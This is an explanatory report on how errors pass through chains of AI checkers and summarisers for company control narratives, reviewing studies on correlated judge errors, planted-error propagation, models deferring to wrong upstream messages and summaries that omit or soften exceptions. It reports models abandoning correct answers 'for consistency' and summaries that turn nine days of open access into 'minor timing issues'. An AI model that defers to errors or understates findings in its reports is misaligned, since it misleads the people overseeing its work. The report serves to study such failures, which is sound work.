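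The three language models gave 252 verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all from tasks with rating scales. Of those verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often the models gave that rating to comparable items. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%. Each vendor's more expensive model made the same mistakes nearly as often.

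This limits designs in which a cheap checker decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a better checker. The cheap checker's high-confidence errors never reach the better one, which would probably have repeated them anyway. With the original three language models as the second stage, such designs beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off. The designs did save a lot of money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

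The shared errors may not all come from the models. Every judge read the researchers' own version of the rating instructions, while the human raters had worked from the original. If the raters followed a convention that the new version left out, the judges had no access to it. Rater disagreement may also explain some of the errors, since in tasks with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. The researchers could not separate these causes from habits the models picked up in training.

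The Decider's results on learners' essays were an exception. The language models repeated its wrong ratings no more often than expected. They were still wrong every time, and more than half of their ratings were even further below the human score than the Decider's. Two checkers can both be wrong when they disagree, but the disagreement gives someone a reason to check the rating.

### Stronger models and longer documents

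More capable models do not always overlap this much. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a long document met a single written requirement, which is closer to checking a narrative than most of the tests above. The documents were research reports and records of coding agents' work, and people had labelled all 2,458 cases.

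The errors of three of the strongest models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding records. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Errors this rare would seldom coincide by chance, so even those percentages suggest that the models' errors are related. If "overlap" means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, unrelated errors would overlap by roughly 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The implied correlation is a little over 0.2, though this estimate is rough because the paper reports accuracy in a form that gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. At a correlation of 0.2, the second checker in the example would catch 6.4 of the first one's ten misses.

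Peng and colleagues had also removed requirements that were ambiguous or depended on missing information, so that people could label the rest reliably. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but it excludes many of the cases in which shared inputs would mislead every checker. A company's own policies would still contain such requirements. Running the same judge several times helped up to about three to five votes, but beyond that, most of the remaining errors were ones it made consistently.

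None of these studies used audit files. Most had models judge a short claim or choose from a fixed list, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, but the errors of the strong models in Peng's test overlapped fairly little. A correlation of 0.4 is a plausible assumption for visible defects, but the correlation for a real pair of checkers could easily be well above or below that.

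A company can measure the correlation between two checkers' misses on its own narratives if it knows which ones are defective, but it needs many defective ones. Suppose each checker misses 10 of 50 known defects. If they miss three of the same defects, the correlation is about 0.1, and if they miss seven of the same defects, it is about 0.6. A pair whose true correlation was 0.4 could easily produce either result.

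## What happens to an error as it passes between stages

Two checkers that read the same draft may miss the same error. In a chain, however, each model reads what the previous one wrote, so an error can change form before the next model sees it. For example, a wrong figure may go into a calculation, the result may be reported in a sentence, and a reviewer may approve a conclusion based on that sentence.

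### From a count to a conclusion

Suppose the company builds another chain, with four models, to test whether IT removes leavers' access on time. The first model reads the ticket log and reports the numbers, the second calculates rates, the third writes a paragraph and the fourth reviews it. Only the first model sees the log, and it counts one late removal when there were three.

| Stage | With the wrong count | With the right count | What a person needs to find the error |
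|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 of 25 removals was late | 3 of 25 were late | The log |
| Calculation | 96% were on time | 88% were on time | The log, and the count behind the rate |
| Paragraph | IT removes access on time in almost every case | IT usually removes access on time | The log, the count and the rate behind the wording |
| Review | The control operates effectively | Someone must judge how much the late removals matter | All of these, and the reason for the verdict |

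Anyone with the log can check the first statement in a few minutes. The second is correct arithmetic, since 24 divided by 25 is 96%, so repeating the division reveals no error. "Almost every case" could describe 96% or 92%, and the final verdict contains no number.

The statements in the paragraph agree with one another because they all come from the same wrong count, so a reviewer who checks only for consistency will not find the error. Anyone who later corrects the count will also have to find everything that depended on it.

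*Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks at the handoffs between AI agents, gives other examples. An invented discount becomes a wrong invoice, and a wrong insurance amount becomes a payout with a formal explanation that the contract doesn't support. Both outputs could be complete and correctly formatted, so a check on format alone would pass them.

An error can pass through several steps before anyone could notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, one agent produced a false claim about the task and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one set of runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps. Misread observations, the type of error in the miscounted log, surfaced after a median of 8.5, though that figure rests on only ten cases.

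### Following 346 planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder errors become to detect as they pass along a chain of four agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini with different instructions. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned them into a short report, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

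The chain answered 140 questions with known numerical answers. As soon as the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. The program moved amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

The paper uses Boeing's cost of goods sold as an example, which the Researcher gives as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst derives an 8.3% increase, and the Writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which does not have the filings, approves the analysis for its "sound reasoning". Singh and Pawar say that the error "has been laundered completely", but the Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure, which anyone with the filing could check. The figure now comes with an explanation, however, which may make it more believable to readers.

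The study used two methods to look for the planted errors. GPT-4o acted as a judge and flagged suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without the filings. A fixed program compared the numbers with the known answers and with the Researcher's unaltered output.

| Output checked | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the fixed program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
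| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations. It hardly changed at the last handoff, because the Reviewer altered little.

Some of this fall may come from the Writer leaving figures out rather than from errors becoming harder to see, since a judge can't flag an error that is no longer there. When the researchers later ran a similar chain with another model and no checks, about 39% of the planted errors no longer appeared as recognisable numbers in the final report. The percentages in the table are shares of all 346 errors, and the paper doesn't separate errors that went unnoticed in the text from those that had dropped out. Its count of 82 errors that "survive completely undetected" in the final output may therefore be too high.

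An error missed at one stage was sometimes found at a later one. The paper's breakdown lists seven planted errors that both methods missed at the first stage and found later, although the paper says that every planted error was detectable at the first stage. Both methods missed another 12 at one or both of the middle stages, but these turned up again in the final output.

The paper gives no false alarm rate for the judge, so 72% could reflect good judgement or a great many flags.

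In a second experiment, four other models looked for the errors in the Researcher's output, again without the filings. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% and Qwen3.5-397B detected 87.0%. All four detected altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, since a profit margin that is ten points too high may look absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar call this limit structural, and they are right that skill alone can't distinguish a plausible wrong figure from the correct one, but the gap between the best and worst models shows that skill still matters a good deal. They also project that the best model would detect only 60% to 65% of errors at the last stage, but they extrapolated this from the decline in the earlier test.

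### Gates at every handoff

The third experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and compared three versions of the chain. The first version had no checks. The second had a fixed program that checked the numbers after the last agent. The third version ran the same kind of program at each of the three handoffs, where it marked wrong figures and passed corrections to the next agent.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
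|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their results support gates but are weaker evidence about timing.

The end check ran after the last agent had finished, and nothing acted on the errors it detected. It therefore could not have lowered the share of errors in the final report, and the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked chain is presumably ordinary variation between runs. The paper says that the three versions differ only in where the check takes place, but they also differ in whether the check can change anything. A fairer comparison would have let the end check send the report back for correction. It would have found many errors to correct,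 since the fixed program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage.

The quality scores vary in the same way, since an end check that changes nothing can't have raised the score from 4.16 to 4.44. The paper compares the gates with the end check and concludes that they lowered the score by 0.51 points, but their score is only 0.23 below the unchecked chain's. The scorer didn't have the filings either, so it could rate a fluent report with a false figure above an accurate one with a gap.

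The gates also had the advantage of comparing each number with reference values that the researchers already had. Of the 266 times a gate stepped in, it rejected a correct value only once. A company has no such values for its control narratives. It can run a similar check on facts that appear in source evidence, for example by having a program recount the late removals from the ticket log, but the log won't show whether "a manager" has the power to grant access.

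### How many late errors are beyond recovery

The paper reports that 89.3% of errors escape the last gate. It concludes that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a written narrative.

The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, and the paper subtracts each figure from 100% to get an "escape" rate. But the percentages must be shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. The subtraction would be right if each percentage covered only the errors that had got past the earlier gates, but then the second gate would have caught about half of the 24.6% that the first missed, bringing the total for the two to about 88%. The paper reports that all three together caught 76.9%.

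The paper also reports how many errors remained in the text at each point. As a rough correction, the last column below divides the share flagged by the share still present.

| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged, as a share of all 346 | Errors flagged, as a share of those still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
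| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

Late errors seem harder to catch, but the last gate probably caught more than 40% of the errors that reached it, which included those that the earlier gates had missed or the agents had failed to correct. In the first experiment, where no gates had removed the easier errors, the fixed program found slightly more errors in the Reviewer's output than in the Writer's.

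The same problem affects the paper's formula for the share of errors that survive a chain, which multiplies the escape rates:

survival = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate applies to the errors that reach that gate. The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between this and the multiplied figure to reformatted numbers and rounding. However, they also report that 23.1% of the errors got past all three gates, so some errors presumably dropped out of the text without any gate catching them.

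The researchers recommend investing in the first gate, since it flagged almost as many errors as all three together. This is sensible if the company can afford only one gate, because raw figures are the easiest to compare with a source. But flagging an error did not always remove it. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's text afterward, and most of the improvement came after the second gate. The Analyst may have ignored corrections that the second gate then repeated. The researchers did not run a chain with only the first gate, so it is unknown how well that gate would have worked alone.

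Alternatively, the Analyst may have mentioned the wrong figure while correcting it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in another chain, in which three agents planned a trip. When one agent reported another's mistake, the judge counted the report as a new error. A program that searches for a wrong number could make the same mistake with a sentence such as "the draft gives one late removal, but the log shows three".

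Even a successful flag could leave the report without the correct value. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong value disappeared but the next agent did not use the right one. In a control narrative, a sentence about late removals might then have no count.

### Why a later model gives up a right answer

The later agents in that chain couldn't check a figure because they had no filings. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* that models often follow a wrong answer from an earlier stage even when they have the evidence to check it.

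In one experiment, a model drafted an answer with its reasoning as a message to a second model. The second model received the evidence needed to answer the question, along with the original message, a version rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion, or no message. Only the message varied for each question. The researchers tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, which covered database queries, reading comprehension and questions that combine facts from several passages.

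The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from one set, HotpotQA.

| Original message | No message | Original message shown | Conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on 100 questions | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| Wrong, on 100 questions | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

A correct message helped and an incorrect one did considerable damage, even though the evidence stayed the same. In a stricter version of the test, only the final answer and at most one sentence of the message changed. On HotpotQA, this turned right answers into wrong ones in 9 of 81 cases for GPT-4o mini and 10 of 80 for DeepSeek V3.2, but only 2 of 83 for Kimi K2.6. On database queries, it affected 1 of 113 cases across the same three models, perhaps because the database's structure leaves less room for interpretation.

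Across all tasks and receivers, the message overrode 297 of the 2,667 answers the receiver got right by itself, or 11.1%. The highest rate for any one model and task was 32%. These figures include questions on which the earlier model was right, so they understate the effect of a wrong message. On HotpotQA questions the receiver could answer but the earlier model had got wrong, GPT-4o mini changed its right answer 27% of the time, DeepSeek 16% and Kimi 4%. With no message, the same models went wrong on at most one question each.

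Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 77 of them, the receiving model had adopted the earlier model's specific mistake, so the errors were not just an effect of the extra text.

When asked which of two directors was from the United States, DeepSeek cited a passage placing W. D. Richter's birth in Connecticut, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and chose Wang as well "for consistency". When asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, it gave the correct date in 2010 when it worked alone, but after reading a message that said 2005, it quoted only the passage about the 2005 match. Annotators examined 60 explanations from the two stronger models, and in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence and still followed the wrong answer. An explanation that cites the right clause of a policy is therefore weak evidence that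 the model based its verdict on that clause.

In the three-stage leaver chain, the checker receives the narrative and the policy but no opinion from the drafter. If the company added a field for the drafter to state that the narrative complies, a checker that would have flagged "promptly" might pass it. The same could happen with a second checker that sees the first one's verdict. These are guesses based on a study of short questions with definite answers, which did not test open-ended writing or long chains.

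### Remedies for deference

Several obvious remedies made little difference. GPT-4o mini abandoned its correct answer about as often when the message came from "an unverified tool" as when it came from a teammate. Telling it that the evidence took precedence over the draft lowered the rate only from 26.6% to 25.0%. Having the receiver answer before it got the message did not help either.

Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. On HotpotQA, it left the rate almost unchanged for three of four models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning worked much better against errors that the researchers had planted, cutting DeepSeek's rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. A company that tested this remedy only with planted errors could therefore overestimate how well it works on its drafting model's own mistakes.

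A general warning that the message might contain errors helped slightly. Telling the receiver exactly where the message conflicted with the evidence helped most, but someone has to find the conflict first. Pointing to the wrong location did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on the specific fact.

Another option is to withhold the message. This raised accuracy by 10.9 points on database queries and by 1.7 to 6.7 points on two sets of multi-step questions when the earlier answer was wrong, but lowered it by more than 20 points when the earlier answer was right. Withholding messages helps only if the company can tell fairly reliably which ones are wrong. Gong and colleagues calculated that at least 66% of the messages a detector flags would have to be wrong on the database queries, where most of the earlier answers were wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 87% of the earlier answers were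 right, the figure was 94%.

The detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its flags were right 92% of the time on the database queries, but only 35% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA. Withholding the flagged messages raised overall accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0% on the database queries and lowered it from 74.2% to 73.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Control narratives are probably more like 2WikiMultihopQA, because most of them are sound. Only about 30% of the assumed checker's flags are right, which is well below either threshold.

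Withholding flagged messages and giving those items to a different model worked best, raising accuracy to 49.3% and 76.9%. GPT-4.1 mini came from the same developer as the original receiver and was about as accurate when working alone, but as a replacement it did as well on the database queries as several models from other developers. Across eight replacement models, accuracy without the message explained most of the difference in how much they helped.

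Sharing messages is still useful, since the messages often corrected a receiver that would otherwise have been wrong. When the receiver had its own evidence, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When stronger models wrote the first answer, the effect was neutral or positive on average, though their mistakes could still override a right answer.

### When errors shrink

Errors can also become rarer along a chain. A simple equation shows how this depends on each stage:

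errors after a stage = α × errors before it + δ

Here α is the share of the errors it receives that a stage passes on, and δ is the number of new errors it adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a draft has 100 false statements, and each later stage passes on 60% of the errors it receives and adds five of its own. The total falls to 65, then 44, then about 31. It approaches δ / (1 − α), which is 12.5, and more stages would never bring it below that. If every stage passed on all the errors it received, the total would grow by five at each stage.

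*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this kind but leaves estimating its coefficients to future work. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how unsupported these were, from 0 to 1.

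In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The researchers followed claims from one agent to the next and classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, meaning closer to the facts. Errors persisted in 21.3% of the claims and got worse in 7.3%. The agents deleted another 11.4%, and a further 3.8% had been right before the agents spoiled or needlessly removed them.

The deletions make the improvement harder to judge, because a chain can lower its error score by leaving out content. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, while a single model that could look up documents reached 0.815. In a control narrative, deleting a doubtful sentence about contractors would remove a possible error but leave an omission, which is harder for a checker to find.

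The order of the models also accounts for some of the improvement. The averages for each model and position match only if GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could therefore have fallen because later agents correct errors, or because the last model makes fewer errors by this measure. A separate test of six orders suggests that both are true. With GPT-5.3 in last place, the final score averaged about 0.33, compared with about 0.42 when it went first. A change of model can't explain that drop of 0.09, which is a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment.

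These conditions favour correction. Every agent had the original question, and models are trained on a great deal of material about photosynthesis, so a later agent could use that training to recognise a mistake. Their training does not cover how this company closes its accounts. The agents in Singh and Pawar's chain were closer to that situation because they did not have the filings, and most of the planted errors reached the final report when there were no gates.

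### When errors spread

The number of agents that receive an error also makes a large difference. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false information in six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. They either put the error in the shared input, where every agent that read the input received it, or gave it to only one agent. They tested three Qwen models on HotpotQA questions under both conditions.

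When the error was in the shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, but it fell by only about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. In the second case, the other agents still had sound information, and apparently they often outweighed or corrected the one that was wrong. Likewise, a superseded policy would probably do more damage in the document index that every stage searches than in a single model's input.

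The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the false input. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. For the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents exchanged messages in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds with feedback.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which arrangements would pass on the most error. They gave each agent a clean and a corrupted input, measured how much its output changed, and combined these measurements along the connections between agents. The predictions ranked the conditions well, and their correlation with the measured results averaged 0.84. Predicting the final change from the first one, without measuring the agents in between, gave 0.47. In a separate test, they used their measurements to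 choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more text. All the models came from one family, so the method may not work as well in a chain that mixes models from different developers.

The same pattern appears when an AI agent stores false information and uses it later. *MemDoctor* (2026) followed planted errors through an agent's memory over long conversations. Altered values raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other record held the right information, and by 10 points when one did. By the end of the conversations, 80% of the altered values were still in memory, and the agent cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers.

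The false sentence "HR notifies IT of each departure" is close to the first case, because the later models never receive the interview notes. If the checker had the notes, it could compare the sentence with them, but it might still accept the draft, as the receivers did in Gong and colleagues' experiments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 90% of one agent system's failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it.

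## How exceptions are lost in the summary

In the assumed figures, the summariser drops four of the 40 defects the checker caught. Others may stay in the two-page summary but lose the details that made them matter.

Suppose the company has added a program that compares the dates in the ticket log, so the summariser now receives the late removals along with the checker's flags. The list has three exceptions for the leaver control. The whole example is invented, including the exceptions' numbers and severity ratings.

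| No. | Exception | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The narrative says "promptly" and gives no deadline for removing access | Low |
| 42 | The narrative does not show that the access reviewer is unable to grant access | Medium |
| 43 | 3 of 25 leavers kept access for nine days; the policy allows one business day | High |

### From nine days to "minor timing issues"

The summariser groups related flags, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and writes the summary. Two pages hold roughly 1,000 words, or about seven for each of the checker's 135 flags, so the summariser has to merge some and cut others. This often helps the reader. If 30 narratives say "regularly" where the policy says "monthly", one sentence with a count is better than 30 entries.

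The same steps can ruin exception 43.

| Step | Text after the step | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Group it with 41 | No stated deadline for removing access, and 3 of 25 removals were late | The nine days and the policy's limit |
| Give the group the lower severity | Low priority: unclear deadline and some late removals | The count and the high rating |
| Shorten | Minor timing issues in access removal | Any sign that former employees could still log in |

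Even the last version is hard to call false, since the problems do concern timing. A checker that looks only for unsupported statements would probably pass it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be factually supported and still omit a quantity or condition that the source's meaning depends on.

Some audit reports have to keep these details. XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3402*, a New Zealand standard, covers auditors' reports on controls at outside service providers. When auditors find deviations in tests of whether controls operated, they must report how much they tested, including any sample size, and the number and nature of the deviations, even if they conclude that the control achieved its objective. To meet this requirement, an auditor would have to write something like "3 of 25 leavers kept access for nine days" rather than "minor timing issues."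 The standard doesn't apply to a company's internal summary.

### Merging, ranking and counting

A merged group should be rated at least as severe as its worst member, and sometimes more severe. The PCAOB requires auditors to judge deficiencies in financial-reporting controls both individually and in combination, because several milder ones that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness. Exceptions 42 and 43 could combine in a similar way, because a user account that IT forgets to close is more likely to stay open if the quarterly reviewer also approves access. A summary that lists one exception under "timing" and the other under "wording" hides this connection.

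Under the same standard, severity depends on what could reasonably go wrong, whether or not it has, so the summariser shouldn't rank the late removals low just because none of the three leavers logged in.

A model that combines several inputs may also drop a detail that only one of them contains. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares software for release. One input specifies a verified version of a component and another specifies a different version. The final file is complete and valid, but the verified version is missing. In tests of four fairly small models, the way the agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far a marked piece of information travelled. Losses were higher where several agents' outputs were combined than in a simple sequence. The summariser also combines many inputs, but the flags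 it receives rarely contradict one another, so it may lose less.

Severity ratings can vary widely between models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading models rated the importance of the same clinical details and agreed at a kappa of only 0.177. With a written grading guide, two models from different developers reached 0.662. The comparison is loose because the models and most of the details also changed, but it suggests that the company should define "high" in writing. The definition could include any case where a former employee could still log in.

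Totals can hide severity too. "The review found three exceptions in access removal" gives the missing deadline and the open accounts equal weight. If the company had 160 exceptions last year and 135 this year, the summary might show an improvement even though this year's were more serious.

### How much summaries leave out

There seem to be no published measurements for exception reports. The closest are in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls, all from large US companies. Models compressed each text to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and gave a bearish, neutral or bullish verdict on the company.

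When GPT-5.4 mini wrote summaries by picking the facts it judged most important, the summaries changed the verdict on 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Rereading the original changed the verdict on only 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls.

The summaries tended to keep headline results and omit the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict restored the original verdict for 37% of the filings, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts were added.

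Asking the summariser to keep caveats and comparisons, with the same length limit, cut the share of changed verdicts on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. On earnings calls, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a smaller test, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points still changed the verdict far more often than rereading did.

An exception summary probably loses less, since each flag already singles out one problem and the list is compressed less. If a flag averaged 60 words, two pages would hold about 12% of the list. But "nine days" means little without the limit of one business day, and the filing summaries lost this kind of context. Because the study used models as readers, it doesn't show how often a person would decide differently.

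Medical studies report very different omission rates, partly because they count different things. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites the studies behind the first two rows below, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the study behind the third.

| Material | What the study counted | Omissions | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 summaries of patient records | Errors that clinicians flagged | 46 | 5 |
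| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Summaries with at least one | 47% | 42% |
| 12,999 sentences from tests of AI-written notes | Sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |

The census of commercial products in *One note in three* found omissions in 15.4% of notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of all errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits. *One note in three* notes that differences in method alone could produce a gap that large. A vendor's advertised omission rate of 3% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. For an exception summary, the useful figure is the share of real exceptions that a reader could still recognise.

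Most omissions may be harmless, but some are dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, describes a study of models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, a response could have caused serious harm, and 76% of these responses were omissions.

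Lin and colleagues also built a tool to find omissions. It learned from past hospital stays which sentences doctors usually include in a summary, then looked for similar sentences that a model had left out. For 25 stays summarised by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two doctors each reviewed the tool's ten strongest suggestions per stay. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. The notes for a stay in the study averaged nearly 600 sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary, so the tool had to estimate which ones mattered. The company, by contrast, already has a list of the exceptions to look for.

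### Lost numbers and broader claims

Without its numbers, exception 43 could also become "leavers keep their access after they go", which is much worse than what happened. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on whom it covered, moved from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

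Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek summarized all 100, between 46 and 93 of the summaries had one, depending on the model and prompt. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young patients.

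Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually led to more broad conclusions. The number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the Claude models, the increase in broad conclusions over the original abstracts was not statistically significant. Summaries were less likely to have broad conclusions when the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the models' output.

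In summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high when models wrote them as when specialists wrote them for a medical digest.

The test was strict, since it counted even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", and all the models are now old. Its rates probably don't carry over to exception reports, but the loss of numbers and limits seems relevant. A company that tells its summariser to "be accurate" should test whether this helps. It is easier to check whether a summary has followed a specific instruction, such as "Give the number of cases, the number tested and the policy limit".

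### False flags written up as findings

Most of the checker's flags are false, and the summariser can't separate them from the real ones. It could turn exception 42 into "access reviews are not independent", when the manager may have no power to grant access. The evidence only failed to show that the reviews were independent, so the exception was a question for IT, but the summary would report it as a finding against IT.

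A reader who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice that an exception is missing. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found a related effect in some fields, where a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger based on the abstract than based on the discussion. The study used one model and one publisher's journals.

Grouping can make false flags more convincing. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 20 narratives because they say "working day" instead of "business day". Grouped together, they look like a pattern, and the summary might describe them as a "widespread failure to set deadlines". A person who opened two or three of the narratives would see the mistake, so each group in the summary should link to the narratives in it.

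The summariser also can't report anything about the 865 narratives that the checker passed, including the ten with a defect. If it writes "no other exceptions were identified", the reader may conclude that the other controls are sound. A program could add a more useful statement giving the number of narratives checked, the number flagged and the types of record that nobody compared with the narratives.

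### Checking the summary against the exception list

The company can require the summariser to account for every numbered exception, either by putting its number beside the sentence that covers it or by listing it in an appendix with the reason it was left out. An ordinary program then compares the numbers and severity ratings with the original list. For the "minor timing issues" version, it would produce this result.

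| No. | Severity on the list | Severity in the summary | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Low | Low | "Minor timing issues" | Accounted for |
| 42 | Medium | None | Nowhere | Missing |
| 43 | High | Low | "Minor timing issues" | Severity lowered without a reason |

A person can then restore exception 42 and decide whether the lower rating for 43 is justified. The summary should show any change in severity that remains, such as "high, reduced to medium because the accounts were read-only".

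A program is better suited to this comparison than a model. Chen and colleagues deleted two correct entries from answer keys, or added two wrong ones, and asked models to repair the keys. The models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but only 10% to 15% of the deletions. The models had no full list to compare the keys with, so a model with the exception list should do better, but even then it may add little. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two models checked whether answers relied on documents still in force. They had a register of those documents but did no better than a simple lookup in it, although the scoring of false alarms favoured the lookup.

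Matching exception numbers doesn't prove that the summary kept the details. Exception 43 is present in the table above, but the nine days are missing. The program can also look for key figures, here 3, 25 and nine, and a model can answer a narrow question such as "Does the summary state how long the leavers kept access?"

Asking generally whether anything is missing would probably work less well, especially for merged exceptions. In the study of clinical notes, the best of the eight basic judge designs scored 0.69 at ranking a flawed note below the sound one when a fact was missing entirely, but only 0.53, close to guessing, when the fact was still restated elsewhere in the note. Exception 43 is similar because "minor timing issues" still partly refers to it.

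Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest another test, in which they change one fact in the source, keep the summary fixed and measure how much the probability a model assigns to that summary falls. The drop should be larger if the summary covers that fact. A company could try a simpler version by changing "3 of 25" to "20 of 25" in a copy of the list and running the summariser again. If the new summary still contains "minor timing issues", the summariser is not using the number.

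For exceptions rated high, the company could have a program copy the original wording into the summary. Lee and colleagues adopted a similar restriction. In their early trials, an agent that edited summaries tended to damage the context the summaries had preserved, so in the final version the agent could only choose between complete summaries. Copying exception 43 would take about 20 words, which leaves less room for the other exceptions. The program would also copy any false flag unchanged.

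## Human sign-off and what the rules require of it

The person who signs the two-page summary is the last check in the chain. Under the assumed figures, the summary draws on about 122 flags, 36 of which are real defects. There were 50 visible defects, but the checker missed ten and the summariser dropped four. Even a perfect reader of the summary could therefore confirm at most 72% of the visible defects.

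The table shows what it would take to find four kinds of error in the invented example. The last row applies to the original chain, in which nobody supplied the ticket log.

| What happened in the chain | What the person signing sees | How the person could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser turned nine days of open access into "minor timing issues" | A vague phrase | Open exception 43 |
| The checker flagged a sound narrative | A finding that looks like any other | Open the narrative and the policy |
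| The checker passed a narrative with a defect | Nothing | Read narratives that passed |
| Nobody supplied the ticket log | Nothing | Know that the log exists and ask for it |

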